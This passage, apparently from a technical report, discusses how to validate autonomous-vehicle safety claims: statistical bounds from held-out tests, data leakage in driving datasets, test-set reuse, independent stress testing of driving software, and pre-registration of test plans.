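A valid upper bound is the failure rate at which 12 or fewer failures would be a one-in-twenty event. That happens when the expected number is about 19.4, so the bound is

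19.4 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 0.39%

which is above the true rate, as it should be. Another batch of 5,000 could easily produce 6 failures or 19, with bounds of 0.24% and 0.56%.

The last step of the procedure is the easiest to get wrong. If the developer looks at the 12 failures and dismisses three as faulty test runs, the bound drops to 0.31%. Some runs are faulty, but the developer has to write the discard rule beforehand and apply it to passes as well.

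A developer who dislikes the result may also want to exclude the cells where the 12 failures occurred. This would improve the domain, probably removing about five of the 12 bad cells and lowering the true failure rate to about 0.18%. But the remaining tests would all be passes again and would give a misleading bound of 0.06%, so the new domain needs another fresh batch of tests.

The 0.39% is an average over the domain. The 12 bad cells still fail one test in ten, and five or six fresh tests per cell are too few to identify them.

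### The number of tests

By the rule of three, bounding the failure rate at 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and bounding it at 0.01% takes about 30,000. These are minimums, because after even one failure that many tests no longer establish the bound. A system with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% bound, has only a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 tests.

The developer can improve those odds with a larger test plan that allows some failures. About 10,500 tests with no more than five failures also give a bound of 0.1%, and the same system would pass 57% of the time. The developer must choose between the two plans in advance, because running 3,000 tests, seeing a failure and then switching to the larger plan would give the system two chances to pass.

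Tests spent on checking are not available for drawing. Suppose the developer in Example B can afford 25,000 tests in all:

| Tests per cell for drawing | Tests left for checking | True failure rate in the domain | Expected failures in the check | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20,000 | 0.71% | 142 | 0.82% |
| 10 | 15,000 | 0.47% | 71 | 0.58% |
| 20 | 5,000 | 0.235% | 12 | 0.39% |
| 24 | 1,000 | 0.19% | 2 | 0.63% |

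With five tests per cell, the developer measures a poor domain accurately. With 24, the domain is the safest of the four, but too few tests remain to show it. The best division depends on how failure rates vary between cells, which the developer doesn't know at the start.

Neufeld and colleagues also describe data carving, which recovers information from the first set of tests that the selection did not use. Under a zero-failure rule, no such information is left, as with conditional inference.

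### Leakage

Leakage can compromise a held-out test even if nobody has looked at the test data. It occurs when information from the test data gets into the data used to build the system, usually because the two sets contain near-copies.

Driving data make this easy to do by accident. A camera records many frames per second, and neighboring frames are almost identical, so a developer who shuffles the frames and sets 30% aside will put close copies on both sides of the split. For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at a carmaker, one of whom described splitting images from several vehicles this way. All six who worked on models or datasets had come across leakage, either at work or in academic and personal projects. One became suspicious when a model did surprisingly well on scenarios with little data. Those who had encountered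 leakage at work said they caught it long before production.

Keeping each drive whole prevents neighboring frames from being split between training and testing, but different drives can still cover the same places. *BhopalMLS* (2026) presents a laser-scan dataset that assigns whole survey routes to either training or testing, but 35% of the test trajectory lies within 5 meters of a training trajectory because the routes all run through one compact district. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) reports that about 80% of the validation samples in nuScenes, a popular driving dataset, are within 5 meters of a training sample. When the paper separated the data by area, some programs for mapping the surrounding road lost more than 45 points of average precision, on a scale of 100.

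The best measurement for driving itself comes from Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*. They found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a model's planned path through recorded scenes, lie within 4 meters of a training scene. They trained three sensor-based driving models on the standard training set and again on a set from separate areas, then compared both versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The versions that had not seen the test areas in training scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower out of 100. A model with no sensors, which cannot recognize a place, lost 1.5 points, so the different mix of training data probably explains only part of the drop.

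The loss occurred mostly where the standard training set included a drive through the same spot. The model DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points at those places and 0.7 elsewhere. Its share of scenes with a score of zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%. On nuScenes, another model's collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79% under a geographic split, although the two splits also test different scenes.

Researchers disagree about how much driving models' benchmark scores depend on memorized locations. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a model's camera images with memories of earlier drives at the same location. The model matched or beat leading models on NAVSIM without seeing the scene, but did much worse on two other benchmarks. They also removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop on a test with partly re-rendered scenes, which led them to doubt that models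 do well by memorizing locations. Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment on recorded scenes with two other models, and both lost about 11 points in that city. It is still unclear whether this drop would persist in re-rendered scenes.

Remembering a street may not invalidate a test of an operating domain. The shuttle will only drive on its ten stretches of road, so tests on those roads on new days are a fair sample of its work. But a developer who wants approval for a whole city after driving a tenth of its streets should hold out whole neighborhoods. Even on familiar roads, memory could become a hazard when the layout changes. Poh and colleagues show cases in which models trained on data from a place reproduced its old map labels even where the cameras showed otherwise. Roadworks would be an obvious thing to test, though that is an inference from their maps.

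A sensible split keeps each drive within one set, uses different places for the two sets if the domain includes roads the developer has not driven, and takes the held-out tests from a later period. All variants of one simulated scenario should also stay in the same set. If the set used to define the boundary contains a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h, a held-out test with the same cyclist at 16 km/h adds very little evidence.

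Near-copies within the held-out set cause another problem, because they make the sample look larger than it is. Suppose 5,000 clean tests come from 100 drives of 50 tests each. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the equivalent number of independent tests as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of tests per drive and *ρ* is the correlation between two results from the same drive. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 5,000 tests are worth about 850, and the upper bound rises from 0.06% to 0.35%. Poh and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole drives when they calculate their intervals. That works for scores but not for a clean record, since every resample of a clean record is also clean.

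### Using the held-out tests again

Held-out tests wear out with use. Suppose an unsafe release has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the developer keeps submitting unsafe releases. Even with a new batch of tests each time, the chance that at least one of ten releases passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

To hold the total at 5%, the regulator would have to allow each release only a 0.5% chance. A bound of 0.1% would then take about 5,300 clean tests instead of 3,000.

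Using the same batch every time is more dangerous, because the developer can learn from it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this on random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and split them equally into training and held-out sets. An analyst kept the 500 attributes most strongly correlated with the label in the training set, provided that the correlation had the same direction and at least a minimum strength in the held-out set. A classifier built from these attributes appeared to be over 63% accurate on the same held-out set, although no classifier could truly do better than 50%.

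Their remedy, called Thresholdout, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst submits a question, such as how often a classifier is right, and the algorithm compares the answers from the training and held-out data. If they roughly agree, it returns the training answer, from which the analyst learns almost nothing new about the held-out data. If they disagree, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added. It stops answering after a fixed number of disagreements. The analyst can ask an enormous number of questions this way, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In the random-number experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

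The method would be hard to use for rare driving failures. In the experiment, "roughly agree" meant within about four percentage points. In Example B, the developer's 0% and the held-out rate of 0.235% are well within that tolerance, so the algorithm would normally return 0%. Detecting the difference would require a far smaller tolerance, and the number of tests in the theoretical guarantee grows with the inverse square of the tolerance. At 0.1 percentage points, the formula requires millions of tests, far more than a fresh batch of 3,000.

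### Evidence that reuse is often harmless

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same public test sets for years, and this seems to have done less damage than it could in theory. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two heavily used image-recognition benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new sets was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

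The pattern of the drop did not fit overfitting. If researchers had gradually tuned their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old ImageNet test was worth about 1.1 points on the new one. The team concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced much of the drop to a bias in how the replication matched its images to the originals. After they corrected for it, about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

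Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models and compared choosing their settings on separate data with the forbidden practice of choosing them on the test set. Tuning on the test set inflated the scores on all five benchmarks, but usually by less than the ordinary variation between runs. On the image benchmarks, both methods picked the same settings in more than 40% of runs.

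*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) is less reassuring about test reuse. One explanation for harmless reuse is that developers respond only to clear improvements in a single score, which reveals little about the test set. But many benchmarks now report several scores, so many more submissions can count as an improvement on at least one of them. The paper reports deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks, using the 90th-percentile gap between reused and fresh tests on each. The average of these gaps was about 8 points when the attacker received feedback on several tasks, compared with 4 points for a single score. The attacker made up to 32,768 submissions, and the paper leaves open how often ordinary development produces such gaps.

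This history suggests that a test set can be reused without being ruined, but it is less reassuring for someone approving a vehicle. A preserved ranking is enough to pick the best image classifier, whereas a regulator needs the failure rate itself. An error of half a percentage point hardly matters at 90% accuracy, but it is twice the true failure rate in Example B. Developers of driving systems also get detailed feedback, since engineers want to know where and how each test failed. Most importantly, a developer who may redraw the boundary can exclude the cases the system failed, while the image researchers could not delete the pictures their models got wrong.

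### New software and old evidence

A held-out result applies to the software version tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires tests supporting a reliability claim to use the same software version, and calls for some road testing of every version. For machine-learning components, it considers evidence from earlier versions probably unusable, because nobody can explain well enough what has changed. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, note that treating the failure rate as constant assumes a finished vehicle in unchanging conditions, but real vehicles receive updates throughout road testing.

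Waymo's August 2025 release supports this caution, since it introduced the school-bus fault after the fleet had driven 100 million miles. An update can also make the boundary itself out of date, because the new software may fail in cells where the old software did well.

But discarding all the old evidence would be wasteful. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much of it can carry over when the same vehicle moves from winter to summer driving. Their assessor starts 80% confident that the failure probability in each season is below 1 in 10,000 per scenario, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. They then take the least favorable result across every set of prior beliefs that fits those statements.

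After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the summer failure probability is no more than 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this confidence to about 90%. The winter scenarios replace an estimated 120 additional summer ones, and further winter driving raises confidence by less and less.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) leaves software changes in this framework to future work. It mentions related results for updated vehicles, but these depend on assumptions that the update is an improvement. Weather records can support the belief that conditions are no worse after a change of season, but the belief that new software is no worse comes mainly from its developer, who presumably considers every release an improvement.

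Some methods for handling this problem come from medical software, where it also occurs. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) examines "bio-creep", in which a product slowly worsens over a series of approved updates. If each release may be up to 10% worse than the last, ten releases can multiply the failure rate by 2.6 without breaking the rule. Comparing every release with the original version would prevent that drift, but the researchers show that neither comparison by itself limits the rate of wrong approvals over a long series.

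When new tests are too expensive for every small update, a regulator could reuse an old set within limits. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) describes reporting only coarse results and correcting for all the updates that a developer might try in response. The paper's own version accounts for the similarity between successive updates, which lets it approve considerably more of the good ones. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) presents a tool that calculates how large a test set must be and raises an alarm when developers have used the set too often. Neither paper applies its methods to driving approvals, but at least the alarm would be easy to copy. Tests that have been used too often can still catch old faults that return. If a new release fails them, it has a problem, but passing them is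 little evidence of its failure rate on fresh tests.

### Gaps that fresh tests repeat

If held-out tests come from the same list of conditions as the first set, they will have the same gaps, such as too little night rain or no snow.

Sampling from the operating distribution corrects the proportions, but it includes rare conditions only by chance. A condition that occurs on one trip in 10,000 has a 61% probability of never appearing in 5,000 tests. If the shuttle fails every time it meets that condition, those failures add only 0.01 percentage points to its failure rate. The 0.39% bound would still be correct, and the regulator could approve the domain without learning that the shuttle always fails in that condition.

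## Independent testers who search for failures inside the boundary

In independent red-team testing, people whom the developer does not direct search for failures inside the boundary. Testers who suspect a weakness in a small region can aim at it directly, whereas even 1,000 random tests have a 37% chance of missing a region that fills 0.1% of the domain.

### What independence has to cover

The US National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) calls for testers who did not help build the system, who decide for themselves what to test and how, and whose budget is controlled by someone outside the development program. NASA's *SWE-141* describes such an arrangement for critical software, with independent verification funded and managed separately from the project. A consultancy that the developer hires and gives a list of scenarios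 would not meet this standard.

Pollution audits provide the most useful evidence on who should choose and pay the testers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally picked and paid their own auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. For 233 of the 473 plants in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and independent agencies rechecked some of the readings, according to the evaluation organization 3ie. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and their plants then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, nobody can say which one mattered most,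 but a regulator could adopt all of them for driving tests.

The testers should see the developer's results, including the failures in the shuttle's 14 excluded combinations, because a weakness found there may extend inside the boundary. The developer should not see the testers' plans. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which is about AI companies and applies to driving only by inference, recommends test environments that the audited company can neither observe nor influence. It also recommends letting auditors set their own criteria for success and failure and change the scope as they learn more.

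Separate teams can still share blind spots. Suppose the developer and the testers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, 4% of faults escape both. But Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula for misses with correlation *ρ*, which for two equal miss rates *p* is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

In work on AI agents that audit one another, two auditors with a correlation of 0.5 both miss 12% of faults. Similarly, a simulator that cannot draw glare on a wet road would cause two teams that use it to miss the same faults. The National Research Council therefore wants testers to have their own tools, or at least to check shared tools for hidden errors.

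Neither the developer nor the testers should decide alone what counts as a failure. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes an event at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference where an independent panel settled disputes over reported flaws in an AI system. A similar panel could decide whether a shuttle that stopped 30 centimeters from a pedestrian had failed, preferably using criteria written before the search.

The developer should not be able to hide the findings either. The National Research Council recommends giving the findings to the developers and the managers above them at the same time. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds a public summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous vehicles, is less demanding. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors,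 the assessor must be independent but may work inside the company, and the company need not publish the technical content of its safety case.

### One search, step by step

Suppose the shuttle's testers start with a crosswalk on an approved stretch of road, in daylight and light rain, with one pedestrian about to cross. These conditions are all within the approved domain, so the developer cannot object that the scene is outside it.

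The testers then apply adaptive stress testing (AST), a method first used on aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted it to cars. It works as follows:

1. A learning program chooses a small disturbance for the next moment. It can change how the pedestrian speeds up, slows or veers, and add errors to the vehicle's measurements of the pedestrian.
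2. The simulator moves forward one step, and the driving software reacts. The program does not need to see inside that software.
3. The program loses ln(1 + *M*) points for the step, where *M* measures how unusual the disturbance was and is zero for a perfectly ordinary one.
4. If the run ends without a collision, the program loses another 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every meter between the vehicle and the pedestrian. A collision ends the run with no further loss.
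5. The program starts again and gradually learns which disturbances lose the fewest points.

Four invented runs of 50 steps show how this scoring guides the search:

| Run | *M* at each step | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Shuttle stops 4 m away | −14,000 |
| 2 | 1 | Shuttle stops 1.5 m away | −11,535 |
| 3 | 3 | Collision | −69 |
| 4 | 1, with different timing | Collision | −35 |

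Run 2 scores better than run 1 because the shuttle came closer to the pedestrian, so the program tries more runs like it and eventually causes a collision. After that, the score improves only if more ordinary disturbances cause the collision. Run 4 is more worrying for the developer than run 3 because a real pedestrian is more likely to behave that way.

Koren and colleagues tested a simple driving model that ignored anyone not yet in the road. Their search for failures exploited this weakness and found collisions with pedestrians.

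The testers would next replay run 4 several times and then recreate it on a track with a dummy. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) show what this step involves in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated 1,294 versions of a scene in which a car turns right and meets a pedestrian who hesitates while crossing. They sampled the versions at random rather than with AST. In 2% of the versions, the center of the car came within 2.5 meters of the pedestrian, which they defined as unsafe.

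They tested seven versions with a real car in 23 runs on a test track in California. Two of the versions had been unsafe in simulation, and five of their eight track runs were also unsafe. In one of those five, the car hit the dummy after its software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The other five versions had been safe in simulation, and 14 of their 15 track runs were safe. In the unsafe run, the car came within 1.94 meters of the dummy, compared with 5.85 meters in simulation.

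The unsafe versions drove safely in three of their eight track runs, so one safe track run should not be enough to declare the shuttle safe. But repeating runs takes a lot of staff time. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scene and another half-day for about 25 runs.

### A search on a commercial truck

Most published AST studies used simple driving models, so it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial product. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the planning software of a self-driving truck from Torc Robotics. Torc supported the work and employs three of the nine authors, so the test was not independent, but its design would suit an independent test.

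In the simulated scene, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway. The search could change only the error in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The researchers drew these errors from a normal distribution whose spread grows with distance. The standard deviation of the lengthwise error is 1 meter plus 2 centimeters for every meter of distance. The researchers treat this spread as a limit that a sensor would have to meet, and they did not measure it on Torc's sensors.

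They compared random errors with AST and with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS). DiFS trains a generative model on error patterns, keeps the 30% that bring the truck closest to a collision, and trains again on those.

| Method | Training runs | Evaluation runs | Evaluation runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | None | 2,000 | 0 |
| AST | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% |
| DiFS | 1,000 | 300 | About 3% (9 runs) |

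AST took about 14 hours, including training, and the random runs took 26. This comparison slightly overstates AST's advantage, because the researchers had already tried 15 settings for it with 300 runs each. But all of those settings also produced collisions, and 2,000 random runs produced none.

The AST collisions were mostly alike and required much less likely error patterns than the DiFS collisions. The researchers did not check any of the failures on a real truck.

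### What found and missed failures mean

The truck had no collisions in 2,000 random runs of the scene where another vehicle cuts in. By the rule of three, this puts its collision rate there below about 0.15%, assuming the researchers' error distribution is right. The 94.6% figure is compatible with that bound because AST had learned to choose errors that cause collisions, so the figure doesn't measure the truck's chance of colliding.

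Reweighting, as in the night-rain example, can turn a count of found failures into a rate. If the testers run half of their 1,000 tests in a region that always fails but makes up 0.1% of driving, their 500 failures correspond to a failure rate of 0.1%. The estimate leaves out kinds of failure the search cannot reach, which is a serious gap when a method such as AST keeps finding one pattern of failure. Running every test in dangerous scenes may also be a mistake. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, compared scenario-based testing with accumulating miles and found that neither always works better.

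A single failure is enough to refute a claim that the failure never happens, so developers who make such claims should expect them to be refuted. If the safety case includes the claim that the truck never hits a vehicle that cuts in while the truck's sensors meet their specification, one realistic collision under those conditions proves the claim false. That collision would not refute a claim that such collisions happen less than once in 1,000 cut-ins.

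If the testers find nothing, the developer will want to present that as good news. Its value depends on how good the search is. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that the domain contains a certain kind of serious fault. After a clean search that would have found the fault nine times in ten, the chance falls to

0.3 × 0.1 ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4%

If the search would have found it only one time in ten, the chance falls to just 28%.

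The testers can plant faults in the driving software to measure how well their search finds failures. *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shin, 2026) proposes altering the messages between parts of the software, for instance by deleting an obstacle from the list of detected objects for one second. A search that never turns such a fault into a safety violation has a blind spot. Some planted faults are harmless because other sensors make up for them, and Shin suggests discarding those that never change how the vehicle steers or accelerates.

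If a search finds all 20 planted faults, the testers can be 95% confident that it finds at least 86% of faults like them. Real faults may be harder to find. Shin notes that researchers have confirmed the link between simple planted faults and complex real ones for ordinary software but not for driving systems. The proposal also has no experiments yet. Testers could also try the search on an old release with a fault discovered later, such as Waymo's school-bus error, without telling the people who run it what the fault is.

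### Tests that designers know in advance

Carmakers can design for a test they know is coming. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) introduced a crash test in which a quarter of the car's width hits a barrier at 40 mph, always on the driver's side. In response, 13 manufacturers strengthened the structure of 97 vehicles, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

The institute then ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all of which had the top rating, "good", on the driver's side:

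| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017) counts nine vehicles, two of them rated good, because it also includes near-identical models sold under other names.

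In the RAV4, the barrier pushed up to 13 inches farther into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's side. In the Rogue, the difference was 10 inches. Those two vehicles had visibly different structures on the two sides. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical but still did substantially worse on the passenger's side, so an inspector could not have found their problem just by looking.

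Designing to the test doesn't explain all of the difference between the two sides. IIHS points out that the steering wheel and pedals need supports that also strengthen the driver's side, and that ordinary variation could explain the small differences in the Tucson and CR-V. But IIHS also crashed the RAV4 and CR-V on the passenger's side in an older test, which covers 40% of the car's width, and both did well. Only IIHS ran the newer test, whereas other countries also run the older one on cars with the steering wheel on the right, so manufacturers selling worldwide had a reason to strengthen both sides for it.

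The institute later began rating the passenger's side, and FenderBender (2018) reported that five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating in a 2018 round. These were not necessarily the same models as before. Known tests can therefore improve vehicles a great deal, but mostly in what they measure. Testers of a driving system thus have reason to vary the scenarios in every search and keep some secret. If the developer knows that the testers always send a cyclist from the right, sending one from the left would be a better test.

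### Failures that could not happen

A developer may object that a clever enough search can always find a crash, and that many of these crashes are absurd. The objection is partly right. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that ordinary AST tends to produce crashes that no driver could avoid, such as a pedestrian walking into a stopped car, and then keeps finding similar ones. Even in the truck study, four of the nine DiFS collisions were unavoidable because the truck could not have braked hard enough. The researchers blamed the planning software for the other five.

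Corso and colleagues changed the scoring so that a collision counted only if the car had broken safe-driving rules for more than a chosen share of the run. In most of the resulting collisions, the car was behaving improperly for over a quarter of the time. A second version rewarded collisions that differed from earlier ones. The rules depend on assumptions about braking and reaction times. These assumptions partly determine what counts as the vehicle's fault, so the developer should not set them alone.

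The testers should also agree before the search how improbable a sequence of errors can be and still count. The truck study modeled errors with a normal distribution, which makes an error of any size possible, and the collisions AST found relied on unlikely ones. The DiFS collisions are harder to dismiss because their error patterns were about as likely as those in the random runs.

The simulator can also be wrong. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. They warn that a simulator can report failures that never happen in reality and miss real ones. It is therefore fair for the developer to ask that simulated failures be confirmed on a track, and for the testers to ask to try some scenes there that the system passed in simulation. Where a track test would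 be too dangerous, the testers could use mixed reality, in which a real vehicle reacts to virtual road users. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that this reproduced real failures better than simulation alone.

### Excluding whatever the testers find

The developer could also accept every failure and exclude it from the domain, but then test results would again define the domain, although better testers would be producing them. A narrow exclusion is also unlikely to work for long. When the truck researchers moved the cut-in 5 meters closer or farther away, the AST program they had already trained caused a collision in all 100 runs at each distance, so excluding only the original distance would not have prevented these collisions.

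The researchers also sorted 300 AST failures by their error patterns and found three groups. A typical pattern from each group caused collisions in every scene the researchers tried. Engineers can use this to repair a general weakness, or at least to exclude a broader condition from the operating domain.

Either response creates a new system or a new domain, so the testers have to search again. As with repeated held-out tests, a search may find nothing by luck. If every revision still contains one serious fault and each search has a 90% chance of finding it, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten searches will miss it. A developer who reports only the last search could be presenting luck as proof of safety. The regulator needs the results of all ten, and nine searches that found faults should count heavily against the system even if the tenth found none.

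## Registering the boundary before the tests are run

A regulator can't ask for the results of all ten searches without knowing that there were ten. Held-out tests have the same problem, because a developer could run three batches in private and submit only the best one. Under pre-registration, the developer files the boundary, the tests, the pass criteria and the analysis with a third party before any results exist. The regulator can then compare the results with the plan and ask about anything missing.

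### What an entry contains

Suppose the developer of the motorway system described earlier has settled its limits for rain and wants to show that the system fails on fewer than one rainy trip in 1,000. A short entry, with invented details, might read:

| Item | Entry | Choice it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Release 4.2, identified by a checksum of its files | Testing several releases and reporting the best |
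| Boundary | Motorways, daylight, rain below 2.5 mm per hour, visibility above 200 meters, speed up to 40 km/h. Everything else is outside. | Excluding a condition because the system failed in it |
| Measurement | Rain and visibility readings come from the nearest roadside weather station every ten minutes. A trip counts until a reading is outside the limits. | Deciding after a failure that the rain was too heavy |
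| Sampling | 10 km trips in rain, at places and times that the registry draws at random from September to April | Picking easy roads and quiet hours |
| Number of tests | 11,000 trips | Adding tests until the result improves |
| Stopping rule | One interim look, after 4,700 trips. Pass at once if there are no failures. Otherwise continue, and pass if there are at most five failures in all 11,000. | Stopping at a lucky moment |
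| Failure | A collision, an unintended lane departure, or a takeover by the safety driver that an outside panel judges necessary | Relabeling a failure as a minor event |
| Exclusions | Trips with a recording fault, excluded by someone who has not seen the outcome | Discarding only the failures |
| Analysis | Every trip counts equally. The risk of passing a system that fails once in 1,000 trips is at most 5%. | Trying several methods and reporting the most flattering |

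The measurement rule matters most near the boundary. If the car fails when the weather station reads 2.4 mm per hour and the car's own sensor reads 2.7, a developer with no rule could use the car's figure to place the failure outside the domain.

The definitions of success and failure can also change a result completely. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from research on how widely people share social media posts. A model can be almost 100% accurate at predicting whether a post will get at least ten re-posts, mainly because so few posts do. When the task is to predict the number of re-posts, the same kind of model explains only about 35% of the variation in the same data. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first figure.

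Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran 60,112 scored tests of six AI models and listed 29 choices open to the researcher. Even with two options each, these choices would allow more than 500 million analyses. In one check, Gringras replaced the main scoring method with a simple keyword rule. The keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

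### Interim looks and the error budget

The interim look in the motorway entry lets a very good system finish early while keeping the risk of wrongly passing a system within the 5% limit. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 should not pass. It has a 0.9% chance of completing 4,700 trips without a failure and a 3.8% chance of having at most five failures in 11,000, so its total chance of passing is below the limit. The interim look adds about 500 trips compared with a plan that has none. However, a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 62% chance of passing early, which saves 6,300 trips.

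Without a stopping rule, the developer could recalculate the ordinary 95% bound after every trip and stop as soon as it fell below 1 in 1,000. That would happen after about 3,000 trips with no failures, 4,750 with one, 6,300 with two, and so on. If the developer gives up after about 10,500 trips, the borderline system has a 13% chance of passing instead of 5%. The regulator would see nothing wrong with the final calculation, because it would be correct if the developer had chosen that number of trips in advance.

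### Who should hold the date

The entry needs a date that the developer cannot alter. Hofman and colleagues suggest that researchers could save dated forms in their code repository. This is convenient for research, but a company controls its own repository and could change a date or delete an awkward entry. Outside registries, such as the Open Science Framework (OSF), which many scientists use, issue the timestamp themselves.

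A timestamp shows that a plan existed on a certain day, but not that testing hadn't started. A developer could run the 11,000 trips in private, see which boundary gives the best results and then register that boundary. In the motorway entry, the registry prevents this by drawing the trips itself after the developer has filed the plan.

### Evidence from medicine

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large heart-disease trials of drugs and supplements, all funded by the same US institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onward. Investigators had registered all of the later trials in a public database, ClinicalTrials.gov, before publishing them, but none of the earlier ones.

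Registration requires investigators to name their main outcome. Before it was required, they could measure many outcomes and emphasize whichever had improved. After 2000, 12 of the 25 registered trials still found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If investigators had been free to emphasize those results, nearly half of the later trials might have reported a success, not far below the earlier 57%.

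But other things also changed around 2000, when registration was introduced. Kaplan and Irvin doubt that tougher comparisons explain the drop, because about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. They accept that ordinary care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and that the institute had become more involved in designing trials. They say their study can't show that registration caused the change.

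The earlier and later trials also measured different outcomes. By a count of the trials listed in their paper, 16 of the 30 earlier trials measured something like blood pressure or the narrowing of arteries, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. This difference doesn't account for the drop, because the share of trials that found a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21 among those that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events.

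Twelve of the later trials received their first funding before the 1997 law that created the registry. Their investigators registered before publication but not before the projects began, so some could have known more about their data than "pre-registration" implies. Null results are also common in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that only 33 of 120 such trials significantly favored the treatment on the main outcome.

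### Evidence from psychology

Some psychology journals publish registered reports, which they accept or reject after reviewers judge the plan and before the researchers have any results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 of these with 152 standard papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports.

That gap probably overstates what registration alone would do. Journals also commit to publishing registered reports even if they find no effect, while a standard study that finds none may never be published. The two groups may also differ in quality. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared the two kinds of paper and rated the registered reports much higher for rigor.

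The gap is smaller in comparisons that include ordinary registrations as well as registered reports. *Preregistration in practice* cites one comparison with 64% positive results in preregistered papers and 79% in others, and another with 48% and 66%. These comparisons may be a better guide for driving, because a regulator cannot promise to approve a vehicle whatever the tests find, so the developer would still badly want a good result.

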